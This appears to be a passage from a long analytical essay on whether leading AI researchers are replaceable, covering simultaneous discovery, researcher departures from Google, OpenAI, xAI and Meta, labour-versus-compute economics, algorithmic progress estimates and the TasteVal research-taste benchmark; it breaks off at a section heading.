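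### Discoveries that several people make at once

Scientists have often made the same discovery independently, which suggests that science would have reached it without any particular one of them. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both invented calculus, and Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both arrived at natural selection. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 such cases. They argued that an invention combines existing ideas and tools, and that every generation has plenty of people able to put them together once they are available.

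Another sociologist, Robert Merton, took this further in a 1961 paper, *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery*. He and his colleague Elinor Barber examined 264 cases of duplicated discovery. Merton thought that even these understated how common duplication was, because scientists usually abandon a project when they read that someone else has finished it. Several others may therefore have been close to a discovery credited to one person. He also pointed out that scientists hurry to publish, which would make no sense unless they expected others to make the same discoveries soon.

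Merton still considered great scientists exceptional. The physicist Lord Kelvin reported at least 32 discoveries that he later learned other people, about 30 in total, had also made. Others would have made each discovery without Kelvin, but it took many people to do what he did alone. An employer who lost such a person might find someone capable of the next discovery but still need a whole group to keep up the same pace.

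Lists of simultaneous discoveries include only cases of duplication, so they cannot show what share of all discoveries would have happened anyway, or how soon. Gregor Mendel published his laws of heredity in 1866, but hardly anyone noticed until three botanists arrived at similar results in 1900. Their work is a good example of simultaneous discovery, but it came 34 years after Mendel's.

Without the Toronto team, AlexNet's result might have come a year or two later. A delay like that may not matter much for scientific progress, but it can decide who wins a commercial race. On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent on the telephone, and Elisha Gray filed notice of a similar invention the same day. Bell received the patent and made a fortune from it.

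AI labs mostly protect their training methods by keeping them secret, so a lab that discovers a method second can still use it, and the first lab gets only a head start. Suppose a new method brings in an extra $100 million a month until a competitor has it, and a rival would discover it six months later. The researcher who found it has earned the lab $600 million. The world got the method only six months sooner, and part of the $600 million would otherwise have gone to rivals. If a colleague at the same lab would have found the method after one month, the researcher was worth $100 million to the lab. To know what a researcher is worth, a lab would therefore have to know how close its own staff and its competitors were to the same idea, but it can see only its own staff's progress.

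### Secrecy, large teams and concentrated compute

Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their 2019 study to fields where a few very large teams do most of the research, such as particle physics. Frontier AI is now such a field. A biologist could take up a dead star's subject by reading the star's papers and applying for a grant, but an AI researcher outside the main labs cannot read the labs' unpublished methods or afford the chips to improve on them. Outsiders are therefore much less likely to fill the gap when a leading AI researcher leaves.

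The people best placed to pursue different ideas after a research leader leaves an AI lab are probably colleagues in the same lab whose ideas had received little compute. In the life sciences, star scientists discouraged newcomers mostly through their fame. A research leader at an AI lab may also decide which experiments get chips, which keeps other ideas out far more effectively, even if the leader only means to back the most promising work. A departure could then help the lab if the successor backs different ideas and some of them are better. Nobody has tested this with data as good as the biologists' publication records.

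Secrecy should make simultaneous discovery even more common. In Merton's account, many scientists stop when a competitor publishes, but a lab that does not know its rival has solved a problem will carry on until it solves the problem too. This duplication makes the industry as a whole less dependent on any one researcher, though each lab depends more on its own staff because it cannot wait for the answer to appear in a journal and has to find it or hire somebody who knows it.

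A large team is less likely to lose knowledge when a member dies or leaves, because with hundreds of people working on a model, somebody else usually understands any given part of it. The two co-inventors of a patent may not understand each other's parts. But a member of a large team also has more working relationships, and if Jaravel and colleagues are right, each one lost takes several projects to rebuild.

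The comparison with bombed laboratories probably applies least well to AI. Physicists in the 1940s could do much useful work in a damaged building, but a frontier lab cannot train a model without chips. A lab can buy new chips, much as universities rebuilt their laboratories, but only if manufacturers have enough to sell. Waldinger's finding about recruitment is more likely to hold, because AI researchers also choose employers partly for their colleagues. However, an AI lab can offer a successor tens of millions of dollars, which German universities could not.

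Death also differs from a move to a competitor in that no rival gains the scientist's knowledge. A researcher who changes labs may help the new one as much as the departure hurts the old one. If the old lab loses two months of progress and its rival gains two months, the gap between them shifts by four months in the rival's favor. A lab that cares mainly about its lead therefore has good reason to fear a move to a rival more than a retirement.

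The damage may take a while to appear. Azoulay and colleagues suggested that the co-authors needed years to use up the star's last ideas and finish their existing grants. AI labs work faster and do not wait for grants, so the delay is probably shorter. But a model that a lab releases a few months after a researcher leaves may still reflect much of that person's work, and the faults of a poor model may result from decisions made before the successor arrived.

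## What happened to AI labs that lost or gained leading researchers

Enough leading researchers have changed labs since 2017 to allow a comparison of how the labs did afterwards. Useful facts for each case are who moved, how good the lab's models were at the time and a year or two later, and what else had changed.

The Intelligence Index is a convenient way to compare labs' models in recent cases. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, calculates it by combining each model's results on a set of tests. The company revises the tests from time to time, so scores from different months often cannot be compared. For example, Meta's first Muse Spark model scored 52 in Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026), published in April, but only 43 in Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026), published in August. Ranks are safer for comparisons over time, although they can exaggerate small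 gaps. In July 2026, the top three models came from three different labs and were within three points of each other, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026).

### Google after the transformer authors left

In 2017 eight Google researchers published *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer. A transformer compares all the words in a passage with each other at once, which suits graphics chips, whereas earlier language networks mostly read one word after another. One of the eight, Illia Polosukhin, left Google that year, and Aidan Gomez, who had been an intern, co-founded the AI company Cohere in 2019. Noam Shazeer, Łukasz Kaiser, Jakob Uszkoreit, Ashish Vaswani and Niki Parmar left in or around 2021. Kaiser joined OpenAI and the other four founded start-ups. Llion Jones was the last to leave, in 2023.

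The loss of most of the Transformer's inventors is hard to see in Google's research. Only Jones was still there in April 2022, but Google remained at the front of the field. That month it described PaLM, one of the largest and most capable language models of its time. Some of the credit belongs to Shazeer, who was one of the paper's dozens of authors but had already left Google.

Google fell behind in products. Shazeer had quit because Google would not release his chatbot, and about a year later OpenAI released ChatGPT, which is built on the transformer. OpenAI had not needed to hire the transformer's inventors, because it had been training transformers since 2018 from the published paper. Google's managers declared a "code red". They had the technology for a rival chatbot but had chosen not to launch one. Losing Shazeer's technical skill may have hurt Google less than losing a senior person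 who kept pressing for a release.

In April 2023 Google merged Google Brain with DeepMind, saying that a single team backed by its computing resources would significantly speed up its progress. Nolan (2026) recalls in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* that by late 2025 Google's Gemini 3 model had outperformed all its rivals and OpenAI was declaring its own code red. Shazeer's return in 2024 may partly explain the recovery, but so may the merger and Google's training on large numbers of its own AI chips.

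### OpenAI after the exits of 2020–21 and 2024

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left in December 2020 after disagreements over safety and the company's direction. About a dozen colleagues also left, and in 2021 they founded Anthropic together. The group included Tom Brown, first author on the paper that introduced GPT-3, then the best language model in the world. It also included Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who had helped work out the scaling laws, formulas that predict how much a model will improve with more data and compute.

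Two years later OpenAI was further ahead than before. It had released ChatGPT and finished training GPT-4, which led the field by a clear margin when it came out in March 2023. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in 2019 and built OpenAI a supercomputer, and OpenAI still employed many people who had worked on GPT-3. The scaling laws were also public by then. OpenAI might have done better still if Amodei's group had stayed, but it kept its lead without them.

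Anthropic took about three years after its split from OpenAI to catch up. It had a working chatbot by the summer of 2022 but did not release Claude until March 2023, on the day that GPT-4 came out, and Claude was the weaker model. Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, was the first to match GPT-4 on most tests. By then, Anthropic had raised several billion dollars, much of it from Amazon and Google. In November 2026, its Claude Fable 5.2 led the Intelligence Index.

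OpenAI lost another group of leaders in 2024. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left in May, and John Schulman, who had helped create ChatGPT, joined Anthropic in August. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, resigned in September, along with the chief research officer, Bob McGrew, and a vice-president of research, Barret Zoph. OpenAI had just released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and soon followed it with stronger versions. OpenAI lost first place to Google in late 2025, but it was one of the top two or three labs for most of the following year. In November 2026 its GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second, behind Claude Fable 5.2.

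Jakub Pachocki, who had led the training of GPT-4, replaced Sutskever as OpenAI's chief scientist. OpenAI had been developing possible successors for years. It also had six months' practice working largely without Sutskever, who had taken little part since the board crisis of November 2023. The effect of losing a researcher is best measured against the best replacement the lab could actually appoint, and this case comes close to that comparison. Judging by OpenAI's models, Pachocki did about as well as Sutskever, though a less successful lab might not have had such a strong candidate.

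These exits also brought Anthropic no obvious gain. Its Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat OpenAI's best model on many tests in June 2024, only a few weeks after Leike arrived and two months before Schulman did. Schulman stayed for about half a year, then left to help Murati start Thinking Machines.

### xAI and Thinking Machines

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 with 11 others, most of them researchers from DeepMind, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft. In July 2025 its Grok 4 model ranked first on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. By mid-February 2026 half of the 12 founders had left, including Igor Babuschkin, Jimmy Ba and Tony Wu, and more left later. Grok 4.5, released in July 2026, scored 54 on the index, compared with 59 for OpenAI's best model. In August Artificial Analysis ranked xAI tied with Meta for third among American labs.

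xAI's fall from first to joint third is consistent with its founders having been hard to replace, but competition had also become much tougher. Artificial Analysis counted six labs with a model scoring above 50 in mid-July, up from two in early June, so a lab could improve quickly and still lose places. Musk had merged xAI with SpaceX in February, and said that the reorganisation had meant parting with some people. If he pushed out founders because he was unhappy with the models, the weak results caused some of the departures.

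In January 2026 Zoph, who had become technology chief at Thinking Machines, returned to OpenAI with two other members of the founding team, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz. Murati immediately replaced him with Soumith Chintala, who had led work at Meta on PyTorch, the software in which most researchers write their models. Thinking Machines was less than a year old, and its only product was Tinker, a service for adapting other developers' open models. Individual researchers may matter most at small start-ups like this, because losing three senior people removes a far larger share of the company's tacit knowledge than OpenAI lost in 2024. Their effect is also hardest to measure there, because Thinking Machines had no frontier model before the three left, so its rank before and after can't be compared.

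### Meta's results after the 2025 hiring

Meta had been losing researchers before it began spending so much to recruit others. The first Llama paper, published in 2023, had 14 authors, and Business Insider found in May 2025 that 11 of them had left the company, five for Mistral. Some had left in 2023, but the Llama 3 models of 2024 were still competitive. Llama 4, released in April 2025, was a disappointment and prompted Zuckerberg to recruit dozens of researchers from OpenAI, DeepMind and other labs. He made one of them, Shengjia Zhao, a co-creator of ChatGPT, chief scientist of the new division.

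A year after Llama 4, Meta was near the front again. Muse Spark came fourth on the Intelligence Index in April 2026, behind only models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Muse Spark 1.3, the family's fourth model in five months, came third on 2 September, behind two Claude models (24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026)). Meta then fell behind. Its larger model Muse Wonder, released in October, scored 44 in Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026), about 15 points below Google's best model at the time. That comparison leaves out a stronger version, Muse Wonder Full.

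Meta's hiring is the best recent evidence that a lab can improve its results by paying to recruit researchers. Meta already had one of the world's largest collections of AI chips when it trained Llama 4, so a shortage of chips cannot explain that model's failure. Meta's models improved a great deal after the new researchers arrived.

But Meta changed more than its researchers. Its *Muse Wonder* (2026) describes a "ground-up overhaul" that began 14 months earlier, and training at Prometheus, a data centre that draws about a gigawatt. The new division had Zuckerberg's personal attention and the authority to discard existing software and plans. Meta might have gained a good deal by giving its old staff the same freedom. It also hired dozens of people at once, so its recovery cannot show that any one of them was worth $100 million. Yann LeCun, its most famous scientist, left in late 2025 as its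 models were improving. He had been working on other kinds of AI, so the company's chatbots did not depend on him.

### The departures from Google in 2026

In May 2026 Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder whom Musk had hired away to Tesla, reportedly joined Anthropic. Most of the year's other famous moves were by researchers leaving Google.

Shazeer announced in mid-June that he was joining OpenAI, less than two years after Google had paid $2.7 billion in the deal that brought him back. Sam Altman replied that he had wanted to work with Shazeer since OpenAI's beginnings and that it "only took 10 years" (Moyo, 2026, *OpenAI hires Google AI chief Noam Shazeer*). Shazeer was to lead research on model architecture, according to 虎嗅网's *谷歌Transformer之父跳槽OpenAI，沙泽尔究竟在想什么？* (2026), which attributes his departure to Google's slow internal reviews. He had made a similar complaint in 2021.

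On 19 June 2026, John Jumper said he was leaving DeepMind for Anthropic after nearly nine years (Singh, 2026, *US scientist John Jumper to leave Google DeepMind for Anthropic*, Reuters). Jumper led the work on AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry for it with Demis Hassabis. According to a Bloomberg report relayed by 听雨 (2026) in *诺奖得主、AlphaFold之父投奔Anthropic！谷歌48小时连跑俩大将*, he had lately been a core member of Google's AI coding team, and staff and executives worried that the company had no clear plan for selling coding tools to businesses. Two more AlphaFold researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, also joined Anthropic that summer.

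The largest change came on 5 August, when Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that Jeff Dean was leaving after 27 years to start a company with his long-standing colleague Sanjay Ghemawat. Hassabis gave up the daily running of DeepMind to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, and Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over (Pichai and Hassabis, *The next chapter of our AI momentum*). Oriol Vinyals, who had led Gemini with Dean and Shazeer, and Quoc Le, another senior researcher, joined Dean's company, Discovery Loop. 量子位's *突发，Jeff Dean离职创业！谷歌股价应声蒸发1.34万亿* (2026) pointed out that all three of Gemini's leaders had left within two months.

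Dean's exit probably hurt Google less than Shazeer's, because Shazeer took his expertise to OpenAI, a competitor. Google is an investor in Dean's new company, Discovery Loop. It also supplies the company's cloud computing and plans to work with it on machine learning software. Discovery Loop aims to automate scientific research and, at least at first, was not building a rival to Gemini.

### What Alphabet's share price can show

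Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell by more than 5% at one point on 5 August and closed 4.03% lower, 万 reported. 量子位 put the loss in market value at about $186 billion. The fall must have reflected something other than the value of the four founders of Discovery Loop, because it amounts to more than $46 billion for each of them, which is more than anyone seriously thinks a researcher is worth.

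To use a price move as evidence, economists first subtract what the share would probably have done anyway. If the whole market had fallen by 1% that day, and Alphabet usually moves in line with it, only about three percentage points of the fall would need a special explanation. Economists then list everything investors learned at the same time. On 5 August, investors learned both that Hassabis was stepping back and that Dean and his colleagues were leaving. A Google spokesperson said the two moves were unconnected, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026), but investors reacted to both at once, so the fall can't be divided between them. Investors were already uneasy. Alphabet's spending on data centres had just made its cash flow negative for the first time, as SiliconANGLE's *Google reveals big shakeup in its AI teams as Jeff Dean leaves* (2026) notes.

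A departure can also move a company's share price even if the person's work isn't worth much. Dean knew more about the state of Gemini than any investor did. If he left at that moment, investors might reasonably suspect that the project was in worse shape than Google admitted, and mark down the shares. The price would then fall just as far even if Google could replace him immediately.

Investors also overreact to AI news. In February 2023 Alphabet lost around 8% of its market value, or $100 billion, in a day after an advertisement showed its new chatbot making a factual mistake about a telescope. Peers wrote in *What Google’s AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession* that the August news "doesn't mean much", since Kavukcuoglu was already running DeepMind day to day. It would help to check whether rivals that gained a researcher became more valuable at the same time, but OpenAI and Anthropic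 were not yet publicly traded in June, so they had no daily share price.

### A late model, then Gemini 4

Reports in August connected the departures with a model that Google could not finish. Google had presented Gemini 3.5 Pro in May and promised it for June, but missed that date and two others. Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the company had neglected coding. One of them traced many of the mistakes to the summer of 2025, when managers were preoccupied with protecting search and beating OpenAI at chat. If that engineer is right, the trouble began about a year before Shazeer left. His exit may have made things worse in July, but Dean left after Google had missed all three dates.

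On 30 September, Google then showed Gemini 4 Argon to a small group of cybersecurity partners (Mills, 2026, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*). It released three more models over the next seven weeks.

| Date | Position of Google's best model | Who had left |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | First | None of Gemini's three leaders |
| April 2026 | In the top three | None of Gemini's three leaders |
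| Early August 2026 | Behind models from at least five other labs | Shazeer and Jumper |
| 30 September 2026 | Level with OpenAI's best model | Also Dean, Vinyals and Le |
| 28 October 2026 | First | The same |
| 18 November 2026 | Third | The same |

The last three rows come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon*, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* and *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (all 2026). Coding improved most. On a test of command-line work, Argon completed 57% of the tasks, compared with about 4% for Google's previous large model. A month later, Carbon was second only to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 as a coding agent. So Google's weakness in coding, which engineers had blamed on the company's priorities, largely disappeared after Google changed them, even though Jumper, who had worked on the problem, was by then at Anthropic.

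Shazeer's time at Google is also a rough test of his importance, and Google's rank did not closely follow his presence. Google was behind when he returned in 2024 and had caught up by late 2025. It fell behind again in the first half of 2026, while he was still one of Gemini's leaders, and was back in first place four months after he left.

However, Google had already begun training Gemini 4 before Dean resigned, and Shazeer, Vinyals and Dean may have contributed a great deal to its design. Gemini 4 shows that Kavukcuoglu's team could finish a frontier model without them. It will not be clear whether the team can come up with the next important idea until 2027 or 2028, when Google will be releasing models that the researchers who left had no part in.

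### New labs founded by leavers

The best argument that a few researchers are irreplaceable is the success of the labs they started. Twelve people founded xAI, and two years later it had the top-ranked model. Anthropic began with about a dozen people from OpenAI and now leads the field. Apple and Amazon had more money than either and years of experience with AI, but did not get as far, which suggests that money and chips are not enough.

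However, those two labs are the famous successes. Other well-known researchers founded companies too.

| New lab | Founders came from | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, 2021 | Google | Popular chatbots; Google rehired the founders in 2024 |
| Anthropic, 2021 | OpenAI | Matched OpenAI's best model after about three years |
| Inflection, 2022 | DeepMind and elsewhere | Microsoft hired most of the staff in 2024 |
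| Adept, 2022 | Google and OpenAI | Amazon hired its leaders in 2024 |
| Mistral, 2023 | Meta and DeepMind | Good open models within months, but behind the leaders |
| xAI, 2023 | DeepMind, Google, OpenAI and others | Ranked first after about two years |
| Safe Superintelligence, 2024 | OpenAI and elsewhere | Valued at $32 billion in 2025, before it had a product |
| Thinking Machines, 2025 | OpenAI and elsewhere | Lost several founders within a year |

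Only two of the eight start-ups in the table became leading labs, though the last two have had less time. Vaswani and Parmar, two of the transformer's inventors, were among the founders of Adept, which did not become one, so helping to invent the transformer was evidently not enough to build a leading lab. The table omits forgotten start-ups, which makes the success rate look better than it was. DeepSeek built a competitive model with a staff who had mostly never worked outside China.

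Google and OpenAI both lost many leading researchers and were still among the top three labs in November 2026, which suggests that such researchers can be replaced. Google lost all eight researchers who wrote the transformer paper and later all three leaders of Gemini. OpenAI lost the founders of Anthropic and then most of its senior scientists. Each lab might have been far ahead if it had kept its old staff, but if those researchers mattered that much, at least one lab should have fallen well behind for a year or more after a large loss. The clearest slump, Google's in 2022 and 2023, happened mainly because Google failed to release what it had already developed.

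These findings are consistent with each other if experienced teams are scarce but a large lab has several. A dozen researchers who have trained a frontier model can teach a new company what it would otherwise need years to learn, while the lab they leave still has a few hundred others who know most of the same things. They would then be worth far more to a start-up, or to a company in Meta's position, than to that lab.

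### Money, morale and bad years

Famous founders also attract money that their labs can spend on chips. Investors valued Safe Superintelligence at $32 billion mainly because Sutskever was in charge. If the company does build a leading model, part of the reason will be compute that an unknown scientist of equal ability could not have paid for. This makes no difference to the investors, but it would make the lab's success weaker evidence that such founders have rare technical skill. The same applies to xAI's quick rise, because Musk's fortune and reputation helped it build one of the world's largest training clusters within a year or so of starting.

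Low morale can cause both departures and late models. One DeepMind engineer told Nolan about working 60-hour weeks for a long time because the lab always had to catch up, and said that people burn out. Someone who looks only at the dates may conclude that departures delayed the models, even if exhaustion caused both.

Researchers often leave in a bad year, and this can bias the comparison in either direction. Even if departures had no effect, a lab whose bad year was mostly bad luck, such as a failed training run, would usually do better the next year, and losing people would seem harmless or even helpful. If the cause was lasting, such as too few chips or a poor strategy, the decline would continue and people would blame the departures. Google's recovery in the autumn of 2026 may be partly a rebound from bad luck, and xAI's slide could be due to a lasting problem other than the departures.

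## How much progress depends on people, computing power and AI systems

Labs that recruit famous researchers usually get more money and chips at the same time, so nobody can tell from their results how much each contributed. Economists and computer scientists have tried to separate the effects of researchers and resources by studying what labs buy and how training methods have improved. This is now harder because AI systems do part of the research.

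### What labs spend on staff and compute

Labour accounts for about 70% of research and development spending in general, according to the US government data used in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). Frontier labs spend a much smaller share on people. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects the available estimates, several of them from Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI development. In one 2024 estimate, researchers' salaries were about a third of the cost of training a model.

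Staff seem to account for an even smaller share of costs at Anthropic. Its staff costs were 15% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and it came close to breaking even in the third quarter, so staff probably made up no more than about a seventh of its costs. But those costs include the chips used to answer customers' questions, so the figure can't be used to compare spending on research staff with spending on research compute.

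Cunningham and colleagues explain that an input's share of costs measures how much a lab's research grows when it uses 1% more of that input, provided the lab could not get more research for the same money by changing the mix. Suppose such a lab spends $900 million on compute for experiments and $100 million on researchers. Then 1% more compute costs $9 million and adds about 0.9% to its research, while 1% more researchers costs $1 million and adds about 0.1%. An extra dollar buys the same amount of research either way. The 90% share means only that the lab has bought a lot of compute, not that compute matters several times as much as people, because the compute would be useless without anyone to decide what to run on it.

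The calculation also assumes that labs judge the value of compute correctly. If they overrate compute, they will buy too much of it, and the cost share will reflect their mistake. The average researcher's pay is also a poor guide to what the best researcher is worth. In the earlier bidding example, a researcher who saved 1% of a large compute budget was worth $100 million more than the next candidate.

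Epoch estimates that staff numbers at frontier labs grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. The total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. The rapid hiring suggests that chips were not the only limit on progress, although the headcounts include sales and office staff.

### Whether more researchers can make up for fewer chips

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, which is how much the mix of two inputs changes, in percent, when their relative price changes by 1%. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute and labs respond by using 2% more compute per researcher, the elasticity is 2. Inputs are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, which means that having more of one is of limited use without more of the other.

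Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used the standard formula

F = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where F is research effort, K is research compute, L is researchers' labour, γ is the weight on compute and σ is the elasticity. (At σ = 1 this becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).) The table shows what different elasticities would mean for a lab that starts with one unit of each input and gives them equal weight.

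| Elasticity | Research effort with ten times the researchers and the same compute | Researchers needed to make up for losing half the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 times as much | 1.6 times as many |
| 1 | 3.2 times as much | Twice as many |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times as much | No number is enough |
| 0 | No change | No number is enough |

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between people and compute from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how compute per employee changed as wages rose relative to the price of renting chips. Their first model gave an elasticity of 2.58, which would mean that people and compute can easily replace each other. Their second gave −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that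 neither can replace the other.

The two models use the same data but rest on different assumptions about what a lab needs. Over the decade, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers, and labs spent a growing share of their money on it. Buyers who spend a larger share on an input as it gets cheaper are usually substituting it for something else, so the first model gives a high elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers. In the second, a lab needs experiments nearly as large as its best AI model. AI models grew so fast that each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even as chips got cheaper. Labs still spent a growing share of their money on these experiments, which suggests that they could not use extra researchers instead.

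Neither estimate is reliable. If the first model were right, accounting for the size of the labs' AI models should have left the answer unchanged, but it changed completely. The second estimate depends heavily on a guess about research compute. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures, so they assumed that it was always a third of the compute used to train models, a ratio taken from one press report about OpenAI in 2024. They warn that their second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed. Epoch estimates that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in the same year went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs, which implies a ratio of nine to one. The definitions may differ, but this ratio is 27 times the one Whitfill and Wu used, so outsiders clearly know little about how labs use their chips.

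No later study has settled the question. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the earlier findings inconclusive. They suggest that labs randomly vary how much labour and compute each team gets, then compare the results. A cheaper method would be to ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

Whitfill and Wu treat all employees as equally able, so even a precise estimate of the elasticity would not show how replaceable a top researcher is. If the elasticity is low, a lab that is short of chips gains little from hiring more people. It could still gain a great deal from someone who wastes fewer experiments, since that person in effect adds compute. A chip shortage could therefore make the best researchers more valuable while making most others less useful.

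The early history of computer weather forecasting suggests what happens when a field needs both skilled people and computing power. *The First Compute Arms Race* (Yang, 2025) describes how an American team made the first such forecast in 1950. A group at Tokyo University quickly published work extending it, and was the first to apply one of these models to typhoon paths. But the group had only a slow machine built from mechanical relays, and Japan did not start routine computer forecasts until 1959, when its weather agency got an IBM computer. Almost a dozen of the group's graduate students left for American universities in the 1950s and early 1960s.

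Britain's weather office made little progress from 1956 to 1959, while borrowing a university's computer at weekends. It then bought its own, but took another six years to begin routine forecasts, starting only after a new director gave the staff one month to do so. Sweden was faster than either country. It had one of the world's best computers by the end of 1953, and the eminent meteorologist Carl-Gustaf Rossby had moved back from the United States and invited his former colleagues to join him. By 1954 they were making real-time forecasts for military exercises. Waldinger found that German universities recovered from the loss of buildings sooner than from the loss of scientists, but the Japanese group's experience shows that excellent scientists can also make little progress for years without the right computer.

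### A few ideas that needed a lot of compute

Ilya Sutskever wrote in 2016 that powerful ideas come from top people. If he was right, a few ideas should account for much of the progress in AI. Computer scientists can check this by measuring how much less compute a new method needs to reach the same result. One widely used estimate is that better methods made language model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

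In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues investigated where that gain came from. They removed improvements one at a time from a small modern language model and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements had each raised training efficiency by less than a factor of two, and some overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the switch to the transformer, suggested a 21.7-fold improvement over an LSTM, an older type of network, but the actual improvement at that small size was 7.9-fold.

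The researchers then trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with compute. They estimated it at about 77-fold for 2017 computing budgets. Extrapolating to 2023 budgets, they estimated that switching from the LSTM to an early transformer gave a 352-fold gain. Balancing model size and training data better gave another 3.7-fold, and everything else they counted gave 2.6-fold, which multiplies to a total of roughly 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply, the first two changes account for 88% of the total.

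Eight researchers at Google wrote the transformer paper, which seems to support the view that a few people matter enormously, but OpenAI and others could work from the published paper. The second change, in how developers balance model size and data, also suggests that others can take over. In 2020 a team at OpenAI that included Jared Kaplan and Dario Amodei published a rule for this balance. It called for too little data, and researchers at DeepMind corrected it two years later.

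Much of the measured progress also came from larger budgets. A lab that adopted the transformer in 2017 and then trained larger and larger ones, without any new ideas, would have increased its efficiency advantage over LSTMs every year. Gundlach and colleagues found that the measured rate of progress depends on which model is used as the baseline. A series of growing transformers with one later improvement gains about 63% a year in efficiency compared with LSTMs, but shows no yearly gain compared with ordinary transformers.

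For the same reason, a lab needs compute to recognise a good idea as well as to benefit from it. Someone who had tested the transformer only at very small scale would have seen a modest improvement and might have dropped it. Research taste may be most useful when a person has to judge from a small experiment what will happen in one thousands of times larger. A lab with plenty of chips can run the larger experiment instead, so it needs that judgement less.

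These results rest on a long extrapolation, because the largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million adjustable weights, a tiny fraction of the number in a frontier model. Gundlach and colleagues did not test improvements in training data, and their study stops in 2023, before labs made large gains by training models to reason at length. The 22,000-fold estimate is 6.5 times their total, which may leave out many small improvements or a few unknown ones.

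### A test of research taste

If the scarce skill is choosing and interpreting experiments, the most important question is whether AI systems can learn it. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) divides research taste into picking problems worth solving, designing experiments, and drawing conclusions from the results, and tests AI systems on the last two.

It consists of eight open-ended tasks in AI development, such as choosing training data, training language models and making models resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks secret so that models cannot learn the answers in advance, but they published a similar, unused task. In that task, the researcher must select 500 million tokens (words or parts of words) from about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web text in nine languages, so that a small model trained on the selection predicts good text as well as possible.

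The person or model being tested describes an experiment in words, and a second AI system, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the program, runs it on one chip and reports the result. This keeps programming skill from affecting the comparison. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of chip time within 120 hours.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Nvidia and the University of Oxford. They paid each expert to study the subject for four to 16 hours before starting, and did not allow them to use AI to design or interpret experiments. At least two experts tried each task, and the best human attempt was the baseline. If that attempt took 40 hours of chip time to reach a score and a model took 20 to reach the same score, the model's multiplier is 2.

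Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, so it needed less than half the experimental compute of the best expert on each task. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. GPT-4, released in 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. The best models' multipliers doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and have doubled about every three months since. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

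The models' final scores improved much more slowly. Performance, measured by the best result a model reached in the full 40 hours, doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of recent acceleration. Models have therefore improved much faster at matching an expert's result than at surpassing it. The strongest experts were also better at telling a real improvement from luck. They measured early on how much results varied between runs and ignored gains smaller than that variation, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

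Jaffe and Sherburn used another AI model to classify 540 of the models' solutions by originality, and it found none with a truly new component. The experts' solutions had none either, so this does little to show that people are more original. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent something like the transformer.

The tasks also come with a quick and accurate score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the scoring method was not hidden from the experts.

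Anthropic's TASTE benchmark tests how well models judge which proposed studies are worth doing, which is closer to the part of taste that TasteVal leaves out. In each of its 92 questions, a model chooses between two proposals for AI safety research, and its choice is compared with that of experienced researchers. Human researchers agreed with the benchmark's answers about 77% of the time, and models did worse. However, the people who set the answers could discuss the proposals and change their minds, while the models could not.

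Jaffe and Sherburn valued the 24 experts' time at $119 an hour, or roughly $240,000 for a full working year. The experts were well-qualified researchers, but most were probably not among the few who get offers of tens of millions of dollars. Opus 5.5 beat the best of about three of them on each task, so the result is better evidence that AI can replace good researchers than that it can replace the most sought-after ones.

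### Faster progress at Anthropic

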